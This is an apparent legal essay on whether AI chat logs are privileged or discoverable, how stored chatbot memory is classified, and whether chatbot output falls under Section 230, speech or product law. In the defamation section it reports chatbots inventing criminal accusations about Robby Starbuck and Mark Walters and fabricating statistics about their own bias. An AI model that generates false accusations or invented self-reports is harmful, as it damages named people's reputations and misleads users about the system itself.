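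The first state court rulings came on consecutive days in June. Foley & Lardner's *Texas Business Court Weighs In on Discoverability of AI Prompts* (2026) describes the Texas case, *Tate Group Automotive v. Legacy Automotive Capital*. Judge Grant Dorfman privately read the ChatGPT conversations of a company executive, Kris Tate, and held that they could be work product. The defendants had argued that the doctrine did not cover a non-lawyer's chats. Haynes Boone's *Work Product Protection Can Extend to a Litigant's AI Conversations* adds their alternative argument, that Tate had waived any protection by sharing information with ChatGPT. Dorfman still ordered Tate to identify every document from the case that he had given to ChatGPT. According to ACEDS's *Your Protective Order Wasn't Written for ChatGPT* (2026), the list had to include material covered by a court's confidentiality order. A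 litigant can therefore win the argument about privilege and still be in trouble for uploading the other side's documents.

The New York case, *Assini v Hayward* (2026), arose from a dispute over a company called Alpha Tech Lending. The plaintiffs subpoenaed OpenAI rather than the user, John Recchio, who was defending himself. They wanted the prompts, uploads and replies he had used to write his court papers, and anything in his account that mentioned the plaintiffs, the company or the case. The trial judge, Rhonda Fischer, found the reasoning in *Morgan* persuasive and quashed the subpoena. She did not mention the Stored Communications Act, which might have blocked it for another reason. She also said Recchio's use of AI was frustrating the litigation and warned him that he could face sanctions.

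That summer, Judge Debra Squires-Lee in Massachusetts followed *Heppner* and distinguished *Morgan*. A plaintiff's girlfriend had used ChatGPT to create legal documents for his case, and the judge held that they were not work product because no lawyer had been involved (Berkman, 2026, *Massachusetts court rejects work product protection for AI documents by girlfriend*). Other judges may disagree, because the federal rule's phrase "by or for" a party could arguably cover a partner who helps.

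A federal court in Florida took a middle position on October 21, 2026, in *Fontainebleau Florida Hotel v. Boteach*. According to Crowell & Moring's *Crowell Tracker of Court Rulings on Legal Privilege and Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2026), the defendant sought to withhold all his communications with AI platforms. The court wrote that a party's use of AI "does not automatically establish either discoverability or protection". It held that work product can include material prepared with AI without a lawyer's direction, but that the defendant must support his claim for each document with evidence that he was preparing for litigation.

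| Ruling, 2026 | Protection at issue | View of the AI system | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Warner*, Patti | Work product | A tool | Protected |
| *Heppner*, Rakoff | Both | A third party | Not protected |
| *Morgan*, Dominguez Braswell | Work product | A tool with a third party behind it | Protected, except the tool's name |
| *Tate*, Dorfman | Work product | Sharing with it was not a waiver | Protected, but he must list the documents he gave it |
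| *Assini*, Fischer | Work product | The same as in *Morgan* | Subpoena to OpenAI quashed |
| Massachusetts case, Squires-Lee | Work product | Not the deciding issue | Not protected, because no lawyer was involved |
| *Fontainebleau* | Work product | Not decisive either way | Possible, document by document |

The split between tool and third party is less neat than it looks in the table. Rakoff rejected the work-product claim because no lawyer had been involved, and he would have had to reject it even if he had called Claude a tool. In *Gen-AI Functions as an Interlocutor*, published by a federal court bar association in New York, Langan, Herrera and Nugent (2026) explain that the appeals court above him had long limited work product in criminal cases to material prepared by a lawyer or at a lawyer's request. The judges in *Warner* and *Morgan* applied the broader civil rule. However, Rakoff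 disagreed with *Shih v. Petal Card*, a 2021 civil ruling from his own district that had protected a party's own material, so his reasoning could spread to civil cases.

In an ordinary civil suit over her deposit, the tenant would have a reasonable claim to work-product protection for the chat. Like Warner and Morgan, she has no lawyer, and she filed suit three weeks after the chat. The landlord's lawyer would answer that she had only been asking about her rights and had not yet decided to sue. That argument is serious in a state such as New York, which protects only material prepared solely for litigation. Even if the court protected the chat, the landlord's lawyer could still ask her under oath about the dog.

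Work-product protection also has limits when professionals use AI. In May 2025, a federal court in California treated prompts and AI settings as attorney work product in *Concord Music Group v. Anthropic*, according to Mondaq's *Ask AI, Lose Privilege*. But Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026) reports a recent ruling about an expert whose team had used AI prompts to choose which documents she reviewed. The judge held that the disclosure rules covered the prompts because they were part of the basis for her opinions. The team had not kept a complete record of the prompts.

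All of these are trial-level rulings. An appellate ruling on privilege may take years, because the Supreme Court held in *Mohawk Industries v. Carpenter* (2009) that a party ordered to disclose privileged material generally cannot appeal as of right until the final judgment. Jacklin-Levin (2026) writes in *Watch out for AI's potential impact on legal privilege* that similar questions have come up in South Africa and the United Kingdom.

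### Does the machine count as an outsider?

Whether a chatbot is a third party matters most to a client who has a lawyer and also uses AI. She might use a chatbot to translate an email to her lawyer, summarize her records before a meeting, or explain the advice she got. If the chatbot is a third party, she may waive her privilege each time.

Bridget Mary McCormack, a former chief justice of Michigan, and Shlomo Klapper, who runs a company that makes AI for courts, argue that Rakoff wrongly treated a program as a person. As Langan and colleagues summarize the argument, the waiver rule exists because a person who hears a secret may testify about it, be forced to produce it, or choose to reveal it. McCormack and Klapper say Claude can't testify or choose to reveal a secret, so using it is more like typing in a cloud-based word processor. They would first ask whether the information was privileged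 and only then whether using the tool had waived the privilege.

Curl and Kshirsagar (2026), in *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner*, think Rakoff reached the right result but should have stopped after finding that Claude was not Heppner's lawyer. They point out that Heppner would also have had no privilege if he had searched Google for defence strategies or consulted a knowledgeable friend. They object to Rakoff's reasoning about confidentiality because Google and Microsoft have terms much like Anthropic's, yet lawyers routinely store privileged files with them. The ABA permits this if lawyers take reasonable precautions, and in Formal Opinion 512 it extended that approach to lawyers' use of generative AI. They also find Rakoff inconsistent, since he treated Claude as software when he discussed the attorney-client relationship and as a listener when he discussed confidentiality.

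Langan and colleagues defend the ruling by arguing that AI systems differ from storage. Companies may train new models on what users type, and researchers have repeatedly made language models reproduce parts of their training data word for word. An unusual combination of names and events from one client's prompt could in theory appear in an answer to a stranger. Langan and colleagues concede that this risk may be very small. They also argue that a system with memory is more like a participant in a conversation than a filing cabinet, because it can recall what a user told it in earlier sessions.

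These differences justify examining how each service is set up, but not treating every chatbot as a third party. The training argument does not apply to a user who has opted out of training. Memory that only the user can access does not reveal her secrets to anyone else, and a company can also be forced to produce files from ordinary cloud storage. Rakoff's reasoning about confidentiality is therefore the part of *Heppner* that other courts are most likely to reject, just as courts and bar associations rejected the early warnings about email. His finding that a chatbot is not a lawyer will probably last, because even his critics Curl and Kshirsagar accept it.

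New York's email statute might already protect a client who uses AI to translate a message to her lawyer, if a judge accepts that the AI company helped deliver or "facilitate" the message. Heppner could not have relied on the statute even if he had written to his lawyers, because federal courts apply federal privilege law in criminal cases.

### A privilege for talking to AI

Some people want legislatures to go further and protect conversations with AI directly. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called for an "AI privilege" in June 2025, while his company was fighting an order to preserve users' chats. He wrote that talking to an AI should be like talking to a lawyer or a doctor. On a podcast the next month, he said people, especially young people, were using ChatGPT as a therapist. Nils Gilman, a historian, proposed a similar privilege in the *New York Times* that November.

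Robbins had opposed the idea a few days earlier in *Against an AI Privilege*. In the passage Rakoff quoted, Robbins argues that privileges protect a relationship with a licensed professional who owes duties to the client and can face discipline. Unlike a lawyer, a chatbot has no licence that it could lose for revealing secrets. Supporters of a privilege can reply that a statute could impose duties on the company instead, for example by banning training on protected chats and penalising their disclosure. That would meet only part of Robbins's objection, because professionals owe their clients competent advice as well as confidentiality.

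The usual argument for any privilege is that people would not speak frankly without it. In *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996), the Supreme Court recognized a privilege for psychotherapy partly because, without one, patients would say less and the evidence would never exist. The argument is weaker for chatbots because many people already confide in them without a privilege, so creating one would deprive courts of evidence that now exists. Supporters of a chatbot privilege might answer that many users don't know a court can obtain their chats, and will say less as cases like Heppner's become better known.

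Fairness is a better argument. A wealthy client can pay an interpreter or an accountant to help her communicate with her lawyer, and *Kovel* protects those conversations. According to Curl and Kshirsagar, a legal interpreter costs $50 to $150 an hour and a forensic accountant costs $300 to $500. A poorer client who uses AI for the same work risks losing her privilege. But this argument supports protecting chats only for clients who already have lawyers, and Curl and Kshirsagar doubt that a person could have an attorney-client relationship with software.

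A general privilege would also need exceptions. Lawyers cannot use attorney-client privilege to hide a client's plan to commit a crime, and many therapists must warn people whom a patient threatens. Lawmakers would have to decide whether similar limits apply when someone discusses violence with a chatbot, as the Tumbler Ridge shooter did. They would also have to decide who could assert the privilege. If only the user could, a bereaved family might still use a relative's chats in a suit against the company. But the family could have trouble getting other users' chats to show that the chatbot had given dangerous answers before, so the privilege would also protect the company.

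Federal judges are unlikely to create such a privilege themselves. When the Supreme Court recognized the psychotherapist privilege, all 50 states had already adopted some version of it, and no comparable consensus exists for AI. Legislators could more easily extend the email statutes so that a privileged communication does not lose its status solely because an AI system translated, summarized or stored it. Such a law would protect a client who pasted her lawyer's letter into a chatbot, but not the tenant, who never had a lawyer.

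## Stored memory as the user's papers or the company's records

The privilege rulings concern chats, which a user can reread and print. An AI service may also keep notes the user asked for and conclusions its software drew about her. Some of this memory may be stored only on her device. The law could treat such material as the user's papers, as the company's business records, or as *personal data*, the European term for information relating to an identifiable person.

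| Kind of memory | The tenant's example | As her papers | As the company's record | As personal data in Europe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saved chat logs | The chat about the deposit | Strong case: she wrote half and can delete it | The company stores it and may train on it | Yes |
| Facts she told it to keep | "I own a dog" | Strong case: it resembles a calendar entry | Weak case: the note exists for her use | Yes |
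| Facts the system inferred | "Probably short of money" | Weak case, especially if she cannot see it | Strong case: the company's software wrote it | Yes |
| Memory only on her device | Any of these, on her laptop | Strongest case | None: the company has no copy | Yes, but the company may have no duties if it never receives it |

One item can fit all three categories because different rules depend on different facts. In an American civil suit, a party must produce relevant documents within its "possession, custody, or control", even if someone else owns them. The copyright litigation against OpenAI shows how that rule can affect users.

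### Chats that users had deleted

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for copying its articles. A dozen similar cases later joined the suit before Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan (Hendrix, 2026, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*). The news organizations wanted users' chats to show how often ChatGPT reproduced their work, but OpenAI normally erased chats that users deleted. At a conference in January 2025, the court suggested that people who used ChatGPT to get around a paywall might delete their chats to avoid liability. The surviving chats would then understate the copying (proposed order, U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2025).

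On May 13, 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI, in *In re OpenAI*, to keep all output logs it would otherwise have deleted. Aidan Hunt, a ChatGPT user, asked to join the case to object, and Wang refused. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her order on June 26. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data in IP Suit* (2025) reports that he called it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because the chats might infringe copyright. The inference is reasonable for some users, but the order also covered people who had deleted a chat about their health or their marriage. In October 2025, Wang ended the duty to keep newly deleted chats, effective September 26, though OpenAI had to retain most of what it had already preserved.

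A court can also forbid someone to shred her own papers, but it normally has to address the order to her, and she can contest it. Here the court addressed its order only to the company, and users' delete buttons no longer worked as usual.

### The 20 million logs

The news organizations proposed a sample of more than 1.4 billion conversations, then asked for 120 million, then accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million. OpenAI stores old chats compressed and must decompress them to search their text. The sample ran from December 2022 to November 2024 and left out deleted, temporary and Enterprise chats, according to Anderson Kill's *Special Edition* (2025). The order to preserve deleted chats and the order to produce the sample therefore affected different conversations.

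In October 2025, OpenAI proposed to search the sample and hand over only the chats connected to the plaintiffs' works. Wang ordered it to produce the whole sample, with identifying details removed. In its objections to Stein, OpenAI (2025) argued that removing names and numbers does not make a conversation about someone's finances or immigration status any less private, and that the users had no chance to object. It added that the plaintiffs themselves estimated that only 0.001% to 0.006% of the chats, or 200 to 1,200 of the 20 million, were specifically relevant. OpenAI also pointed out that Wang had refused to make the Times produce its staff's chat logs, and asked why strangers' chats deserved less protection.

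Stein upheld Wang's order on January 5, 2026. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) explains that he considered even unrelated chats relevant, because they could support OpenAI's defence that its copying was fair use. He found three safeguards sufficient: the sample was small compared with the tens of billions of logs OpenAI held, identifying details were removed, and a court order limited how the parties could use the material. He also held that Wang did not have to choose the least intrusive method. A district judge can overturn such a ruling only if it is clearly wrong or contrary to law, so Stein might have ruled differently if he had decided the question first.

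OpenAI relied mainly on *SEC v. Rajaratnam* (2010), an insider-trading case in which the regulator asked the defendants for recordings of wiretapped calls. The appeals court above Stein blocked their disclosure until a judge had decided whether the wiretaps were lawful. Stein treated chats differently because ChatGPT's users had voluntarily given OpenAI their words, whereas the people on the calls did not know that the government was recording them. His second reason was that the wiretaps might have been illegal, while nobody questioned OpenAI's right to keep the logs.

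Legality is the stronger of the two reasons. Disclosing an illegal recording adds to the harm of making it, and no such problem arose with the logs. Voluntariness looks weaker since *Chatrie*, in which the Supreme Court held that people do not give up their privacy against the police by using ordinary phone services. But Stein's decision can stand alongside *Chatrie* because he did not hold that users gave up their privacy. He accepted that their interest was "sincere" and weighed it against the plaintiffs' need for evidence, as judges do in civil cases.

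### More logs, and a real journal

In March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce two more sets of logs, one of 78 million and one of 10 million, and to work out with the plaintiffs how to remove identifying details. ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), a blog that follows AI copyright cases, quotes her finding that OpenAI's witness had not prepared properly for questioning. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that the logs dated from before OpenAI installed a filter to stop ChatGPT reproducing copyrighted books and articles.

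The same order required OpenAI to hand over parts of a journal kept by its president, Greg Brockman. So even if a user persuades a court that her chats are a kind of diary, the other side in a civil suit may still obtain them.

Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports that in July the news organizations asked the court to punish OpenAI for deleting logs and for hiding tools that could search for their work for two years. They alleged that OpenAI had assembled about 78 million anonymized chats for its own use before the Times sued (Сизов, 2026, *OpenAI приховував докази в судовому процесі щодо авторських прав ChatGPT*). If that is true, OpenAI had itself done the kind of analysis it was resisting on privacy grounds. In September, the parties asked Stein to decide the fair-use question without a trial.

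### How far the journal comparison goes

These orders concern chat logs in a civil suit, so *Chatrie* is a better guide to whether police need a warrant for other kinds of memory. Justice Kagan called Google's Location History a "personal journal" because users consulted it and could edit it.

Saved chats fit the comparison well, and facts that a user told the system to keep may fit it even better. Location History recorded movements automatically, whereas the tenant who asks a chatbot to remember her dog chooses what it stores and why. Even if a prosecutor called her request a deliberate disclosure to the company, typing an appointment into Google Calendar is one too, and Kagan also treated calendar entries as the user's own.

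Inferences are harder to classify. Suppose the system infers from several chats that the tenant is short of money. If it shows her the inference and lets her correct it, she can argue that it is like the timeline Google built from its users' locations. The U.S. Supreme Court mentioned such "content Google creates" without suggesting that it belonged to Google. But the police had obtained locations, not conclusions Google had drawn about anyone, so the remark settles little about inferences.

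The comparison to a journal fails when the user cannot see the inference, because the tenant did not write it, doesn't know it exists and cannot edit it. Her lawyer would do better to rely on *Carpenter*, which protected wireless carriers' location records even though customers never saw them. One of the Court's reasons, that customers had not truly shared the records, applies with some force to an unseen inference, since the tenant could hardly have shared a conclusion about herself that she had never heard.

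Gorsuch's property theory helps her less. He compared Google to a valet who has a customer's car keys, or a neighbour looking after a dog. In both cases, the owner lets someone else use the property for a purpose and still owns it. But if the valet writes down that the car smells of smoke, the note is presumably the valet's. Gorsuch cited a brief finding that more than half the states treat digital records as personal property, but that does not establish who owns an inference.

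Prosecutors could draw a closer comparison from Alito's dissent. He imagined a travel agency that suggests places to visit and, with the customer's agreement, keeps a chronicle of the trips to develop its own business. He wrote that under nineteenth-century law, the customer could not object on Fourth Amendment grounds if a grand jury subpoenaed the chronicle. An AI service that remembers its users to give better advice and improve its product is much like that agency.

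The form of the police request could matter too. A detective might ask only whether the tenant owns a dog, rather than request her stored memory, and the company could have its model read her data and answer yes. Alito would probably say that the police had learned a fact, which nobody owns. Gorsuch thought that a search happens when the government makes a company look through someone's data, so in his view there would still be a search even if the company gave only a one-word answer.

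Courts should, and probably will, require a warrant for inferences drawn from the text of protected chats. Otherwise the police could get the gist of a conversation without a warrant by asking the company for its summary. The case for a warrant is weaker when the inference is drawn from payment details or login times, since the police can often get that data without one.

### Is an inference "contents"?

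The Stored Communications Act raises a similar problem because it treats contents and records differently. If the Act covers OpenAI, the company generally may not give contents to a private party without consent, but it may give records to anyone except the government. If the note about the tenant's finances is a record, the landlord's lawyer could subpoena it, even if he could not get the chat it came from.

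In *In re Zynga Privacy Litigation* (2014), Facebook users complained that their browsers had sent advertisers their Facebook IDs and the addresses of pages they were viewing. The Ninth Circuit held that this information was not the "contents" of a communication, which it defined as the intended message rather than information generated in sending it. A company could argue that the tenant never intended to send the message "I am short of money".

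She has two good replies under the statute. It defines contents to include any information about a message's meaning, which seems to cover a conclusion drawn from what she wrote. Its rules for remote computing services also cover material "created by means of computer processing" of communications from a customer. Those words describe an inferred memory well, although Congress was thinking of work such as payroll processing.

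As with chats, the protection applies only if the company holds the material solely to provide storage or processing. A note that helps ChatGPT answer the tenant's next question might qualify, but one made to choose advertisements for her probably would not. An inference drawn only from login times, such as that she works nights, is more likely a record because it does not concern any message.

### Inferences in European law

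European data protection law mostly does not require a choice between the user's papers and the company's records. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to information that relates to a person, whoever wrote or owns it. The leading ruling, *Nowak v Data Protection Commissioner* (2017), involved an Irish trainee accountant who had failed an exam and wanted to see his script. The EU's Court of Justice held that both his answers and the examiner's comments were his personal data. The court reasoned that personal data can include opinions and assessments if their content, purpose or effect links them to a person.

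An inference that the tenant is short of money would easily meet that test. In Europe she could ask for a copy of it, have any errors corrected and, in many circumstances, have it erased. Her landlord would have rights too, because a note that he is withholding her deposit is also information about him.

These rights have limits. In *YS* (2014), the same court held that the legal analysis in an immigration official's file was not the applicant's personal data, although the facts about the applicant in it were. A chatbot's stored analysis of the tenant's rights might therefore not count as personal data under the GDPR, but its guess about her finances would. The right to take one's data to another service covers only data the person "provided", and official guidelines from 2017 exclude inferences from that category. A company may also refuse to erase data it needs for legal claims.

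California has adopted part of this approach. Its privacy statute lists inferences used to build a consumer profile as personal information, and in 2022 the state's attorney general concluded that consumers may ask to see them even if a business generated them internally. But the right to deletion covers information collected "from the consumer", which arguably excludes inferences. A Californian might therefore be able to see what a chatbot company has inferred about her but not have it deleted.

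### Moving the memory

A company can change its users' legal position by changing where it stores their data. In July 2025 Google moved Location History onto users' devices, and it says it can no longer answer geofence warrants for that data. Where the data is stored matters a great deal to the police, although Kagan thought it made no real difference to a user whether it was in the cloud or on the phone. To get data that exists only on a phone, the police have to identify a suspect and obtain the phone, and they normally need a warrant to search it. They also cannot ask one company to search the records of millions of people.

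An AI company could store memory the same way. The note about the dog would stay on the tenant's laptop, and OpenAI would have nothing to give a detective or the landlord's lawyer. The protection would be incomplete, however, if the model still ran on OpenAI's servers, because the laptop would have to send the note with any question that depended on it. The note could then end up in the company's chat logs, unless the company deleted them at once or ran the model on the laptop too. A cloud backup of the laptop would create another copy.

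Courts can also order a company to keep data it would normally discard. In *Columbia Pictures v. Bunnell* (2007), film studios suing a file-sharing site wanted records of its users' requests, which passed through the server's temporary memory without being logged. A federal magistrate judge in California ordered the site to start saving them. Such an order is harder to justify against a company that never receives the data, because the company would have to redesign its product to collect it.

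Local storage also makes the user responsible for preserving evidence. If the tenant deletes the memory from her laptop after deciding to sue, the landlord's lawyer can ask the judge to penalize her, and OpenAI may have no copy to replace what she deleted.

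## Chatbot output as publishing, speech or a product

Privacy, privilege and evidence law determine who can obtain what the tenant typed, but a different body of law determines who is liable for the chatbot's reply. Suppose the reply misstated her state's rules on deposits, and she therefore claimed $800 less than her landlord owed her. If she sues OpenAI for the $800, a court will have to decide whether the reply was someone else's words, the company's own speech, or the output of a product. Judges faced a similar choice about online services in the 1990s.

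### The bookshop and the publisher

A newspaper that prints a false and damaging statement is generally as liable as if it had made the statement itself. A bookshop that sells the newspaper is liable only if it knew, or had reason to know, what was in it.

CompuServe, an early online service, carried Rumorville, a daily newsletter about broadcasting that an outside firm wrote and uploaded. A competitor of Rumorville sued CompuServe over remarks in the newsletter. In *Cubby v. CompuServe* (1991), a federal judge in New York compared the service to a bookshop. CompuServe could not practically read everything it carried, and nothing suggested that it knew about the remarks, so the judge ruled in its favour.

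CompuServe's rival Prodigy marketed itself to families. It issued content guidelines, used software to screen messages for offensive words and appointed leaders to supervise its bulletin boards. In October 1994 an anonymous user accused the brokerage Stratton Oakmont of fraud. In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), a New York state judge held that Prodigy's control over content made it a publisher.

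After the two rulings, a service that wanted to avoid liability had a reason not to moderate at all. Representatives Christopher Cox and Ron Wyden wrote Section 230 to remove that reason, and it became law in February 1996, less than nine months after the Prodigy ruling. Under the law, courts may not treat an online service as the "publisher or speaker" of information supplied by another "information content provider", which means anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. The committee that settled the final text named the Prodigy decision as one it meant to overrule. The comparison with a publisher therefore easily meets the test for a misleading analogy.

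### Why the broad reading lasted

The statute did not mention bookshops, so a service might still have been liable once someone complained. In April 1995, days after the Oklahoma City bombing, an anonymous AOL user advertised T-shirts with jokes about the attack and told buyers to ring Kenneth Zeran, a man in Seattle who had nothing to do with the shirts. At one point Zeran received an abusive call about every two minutes. He complained to AOL repeatedly, but new advertisements kept appearing.

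In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), the Fourth Circuit held that Section 230 barred Zeran's claim. It treated a distributor as one kind of publisher, so AOL's knowledge of the posts made no difference. The court feared that if a complaint could create liability, a service with millions of users would delete whatever anyone objected to.

Other federal appeals courts adopted *Zeran*'s reading of Section 230, and California's Supreme Court reversed a lower court that had departed from it. A House committee endorsed *Zeran* in 2002. When Congress amended Section 230 in 2018 to allow some sex-trafficking claims, it left the rest of the statute unchanged. By then, review sites, marketplaces and social networks had built their businesses on the rule, as the economic theory of path dependence would predict. Justice Thomas argued in 2020 that courts had read the statute more broadly than its text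 supports, but the Supreme Court has never decided whether *Zeran* was right.

A service loses Section 230 protection when it contributes materially to what makes content unlawful. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), a website made people looking for a flatmate state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children, then used the answers to match them. The Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 did not cover this because the site had helped develop the allegedly discriminatory content. Lawyers now apply this material contribution test to chatbots.

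### Suits over design

Snapchat once had a filter that displayed a user's speed over a photograph. In 2017, three young men in Wisconsin died when their car hit a tree after reaching 123 miles an hour; one had been using the filter. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), the Ninth Circuit let two of the families sue. They claimed that Snap had designed a dangerous product, which they could prove without relying on anything a user had posted.

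A service's design is harder to separate from its users' posts when the design recommends those posts. *Gonzalez v. Google* (2023) concerned YouTube's recommendations of Islamic State videos. The Supreme Court did not decide whether Section 230 applied because it found that the plaintiffs had no valid claim either way. At oral argument, Justice Gorsuch had suggested that AI-written text might fall outside the statute.

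In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court considered Florida and Texas laws that restricted social media companies' power to remove posts. It sent both cases back for more analysis, but Justice Kagan's majority opinion also explained that a company engages in expression when it selects and arranges posts for a feed, much as a newspaper editor does. Justice Alito called that discussion dictum. Kagan did not address feeds that respond only to how users behave, and Justice Barrett, in a separate opinion, asked whether the First Amendment would protect removals if a company left the decisions to an AI tool.

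Within two months, the Third Circuit used the newspaper comparison against the industry. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a ten-year-old girl died attempting a "blackout challenge" after TikTok recommended a video of it. The court reasoned that if a curated feed is the company's own expression, it cannot also be information that someone else provided. That reading of Section 230 is doubtful, because publishers always select what they publish, and Congress passed the statute to protect a service that did so. But if the court is right, an AI company is in a weaker position than TikTok, because it supplies the text as well as selecting it.

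### The trials of 2026

The design theory reached juries in March 2026. On March 24, a New Mexico jury found that Meta had misled consumers about safety and endangered children. It imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 per violation, totaling $375 million, according to Crowell & Moring's *Landmark Verdicts Against Meta and YouTube Signal New Era* (2026). The next day, a Los Angeles jury awarded $6 million against Meta and Google to K.G.M., a 20-year-old woman who blamed the design of Instagram and YouTube for her compulsive use of them as a child (Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026)).

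Meta argued that Section 230 barred the Los Angeles verdict because K.G.M. was addicted to other people's content, not to the platforms (Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*). Judge Carolyn Kuhl rejected the argument on June 9. In her view, the statute does not address the companies' design choices, and she had repeatedly told the jurors not to consider content (The American Bazaar's *Google and Meta denied new trial in social media addiction lawsuit* (2026)). Jurors may find that instruction hard to follow, because users experience a feed's design and its content together. Both companies have appealed, so a California appeals court can now consider the point (ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026)).

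On August 10, the Ninth Circuit allowed a large group of similar federal suits to continue. It held that Section 230 is a defence against liability, not an immunity from being sued. Mike Masnick, in Techdirt's *section 230* collection of posts, calls this a huge change because the statute's main value to companies was that it ended weak suits at the start. A judge can still dismiss a claim under Section 230, but a company that loses the argument early will generally have to wait until the end of the case to appeal, and may have settled by then.

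Meta agreed to pay $17 billion to 47 states, ending a federal trial in Oakland in its second week. *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Meta also promised to cap teenagers' daily use, stop notifications during school hours, and strengthen age checks. During jury selection for the second Los Angeles trial, Meta settled with one of the two plaintiffs (*Woman Settles With Meta; She, Second Plaintiff Proceed to Trial vs. Snap*, 2026). Snap settled with both three days later, on November 2 (Law360, *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial*).

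These sums show what companies will pay to avoid juries, but a settlement creates no precedent, and neither does a verdict until an appeals court reviews it. Section 230 still defeats claims that depend on what a user posted, whatever the plaintiff calls them. In Delaware Superior Court's *Doe v. Snap* (2025), a girl's guardian sued Snap, Verizon and Apple for negligence, defective design and failure to warn over material that a man had created. According to Goldman's *Section 230 Preempts Predator Access Claims Against Apple, Snap, and Verizon*, the judge held that Section 230 barred all the claims. Law360's *Google Beats Suit Over 'Pig Butchering' App Scams, For Now* reports that in September 2026 a federal judge in California dismissed a suit over scam apps in Google's store on the same ground, though the plaintiffs may amend it.

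### Three categories for a reply

AI companies and the people suing them disagree about whether a chatbot's output is publishing, speech or a product. The table shows the usual American rules and how they apply to the tenant's lost $800.

| The reply as | The company resembles | Effect on liability | The tenant's $800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another person's content | A bookshop or a message board | Section 230 bars most claims, even after a complaint | She loses |
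| Protected speech | A newspaper or a book publisher | The First Amendment limits damages, and the claimant usually has to prove fault | She probably loses, because courts rarely hold publishers liable for careless advice to the public |
| A product with a design | A carmaker | The maker answers for a defect, in many states without proof of carelessness | She probably loses, because product law usually excludes purely financial loss |

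The tenant would do better with a claim for breach of contract or false advertising, if OpenAI's terms allow such a claim. Whether chatbot output is classified as publishing, speech or a product matters far more to someone who has been injured or lost their reputation than it does to her.

Classifying a chatbot's reply as the company's own protected speech can also hurt the company. The First Amendment then limits what a court may do about the reply, but Section 230 no longer applies, and the company can be sued for defamation like any other speaker.

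### Section 230 and generated text

Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* found no decision that explicitly extended Section 230 to the output of generative AI. Companies have given judges few chances to rule on the question. Character Technologies did not rely on the statute when it tried to dismiss the best-known suit over a teenager's death, and Google did not rely on it when it asked a Delaware court to dismiss a defamation suit by the activist Robby Starbuck. Defendants normally raise Section 230 at the first opportunity, so the two companies' lawyers presumably thought the argument was weak or feared an adverse precedent.

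A company might argue that Section 230 covers its chatbot's output because other people provided the information. The model learned from text that others wrote, and it answers a prompt that the user wrote. The best precedent for this argument is *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016). Google's search results had joined fragments of two unrelated court cases, which put a man's name beside the words "indecency with a child". The Sixth Circuit held that Section 230 protected Google because its software had only trimmed and displayed text from someone else's page.

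But Google had not written any of those words, whereas a language model composes new sentences. The statute treats a company as a content provider even if it is responsible for only part of the content's creation. In *Wolf River v. Google*, a Minnesota suit that Daily Journal discusses, a company alleges that Google's AI Overview made claims about it that appeared nowhere else on the internet and cited sources that did not contain them. If that is true, Google contributed everything that made the text unlawful and would fail the *Roommates* test. The legal scholar Eugene Volokh also says in Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026) that Section 230 does not protect AI-generated content.

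A company would have a much stronger case for protection if its chatbot quoted a defamatory newspaper article and linked to it than if the chatbot invented the facts. An accurate summary falls in between. The first appellate ruling could therefore deny protection for invented facts without deciding whether quotations and summaries are protected.

### When the words are the company's own

In a defamation suit over a chatbot's output, the claimant wants the court to treat the output as the company's statement. Mark Walters, a radio host in Georgia, brought one of the first such suits to be decided. A journalist had asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit, and it falsely described Walters as a defendant accused of embezzlement. The journalist soon found that this was wrong and never published it. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (May 2025), a state judge ruled for OpenAI without a trial. She found that no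 reasonable reader in the journalist's position would have taken the output as fact after seeing ChatGPT's warnings, and that Walters could not show that OpenAI was at fault.

Starbuck got further when Adams (2026), in *Starbuck v. Google*, refused on July 24 to dismiss his claim over 22 statements that Google's AI tools allegedly made about him between August and October 2025. They included invented accusations of rape and an invented story that he had shot a man in the leg and pleaded guilty to reckless endangerment. Google accepted, for its motion only, that AI output can be defamatory, but argued that Starbuck had not adequately alleged that anyone else received the statements, that they harmed him, or that Google acted with *actual malice*. A public figure has to prove actual malice, meaning that the people responsible knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was.

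Starbuck based these claims partly on the chatbot's own output. He alleged that it had admitted giving false information about him to 2,843,917 users and having an "engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives disliked. Google objected that he was asking the court to believe a system he accused of constantly lying. Adams answered that Delaware requires only that a claim be possible, and she would not rule out, before seeing any evidence, that the system could examine its own programming. The admissions will probably not survive the next stage, because a chatbot can also invent statistics about itself.

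Starbuck's stronger allegation is that Google knew its AI was making false statements about him, because he had written to its legal department on July 31 and August 12, 2025, before any of the 22 statements. Walters had no comparable evidence, and the judge in his case ruled after both sides had gathered facts, so the two decisions do not conflict. If courts let such letters establish knowledge, a person who complains to an AI company will be in a stronger position than Zeran was with AOL. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) notes that Starbuck had earlier filed and dropped a similar case against Meta.

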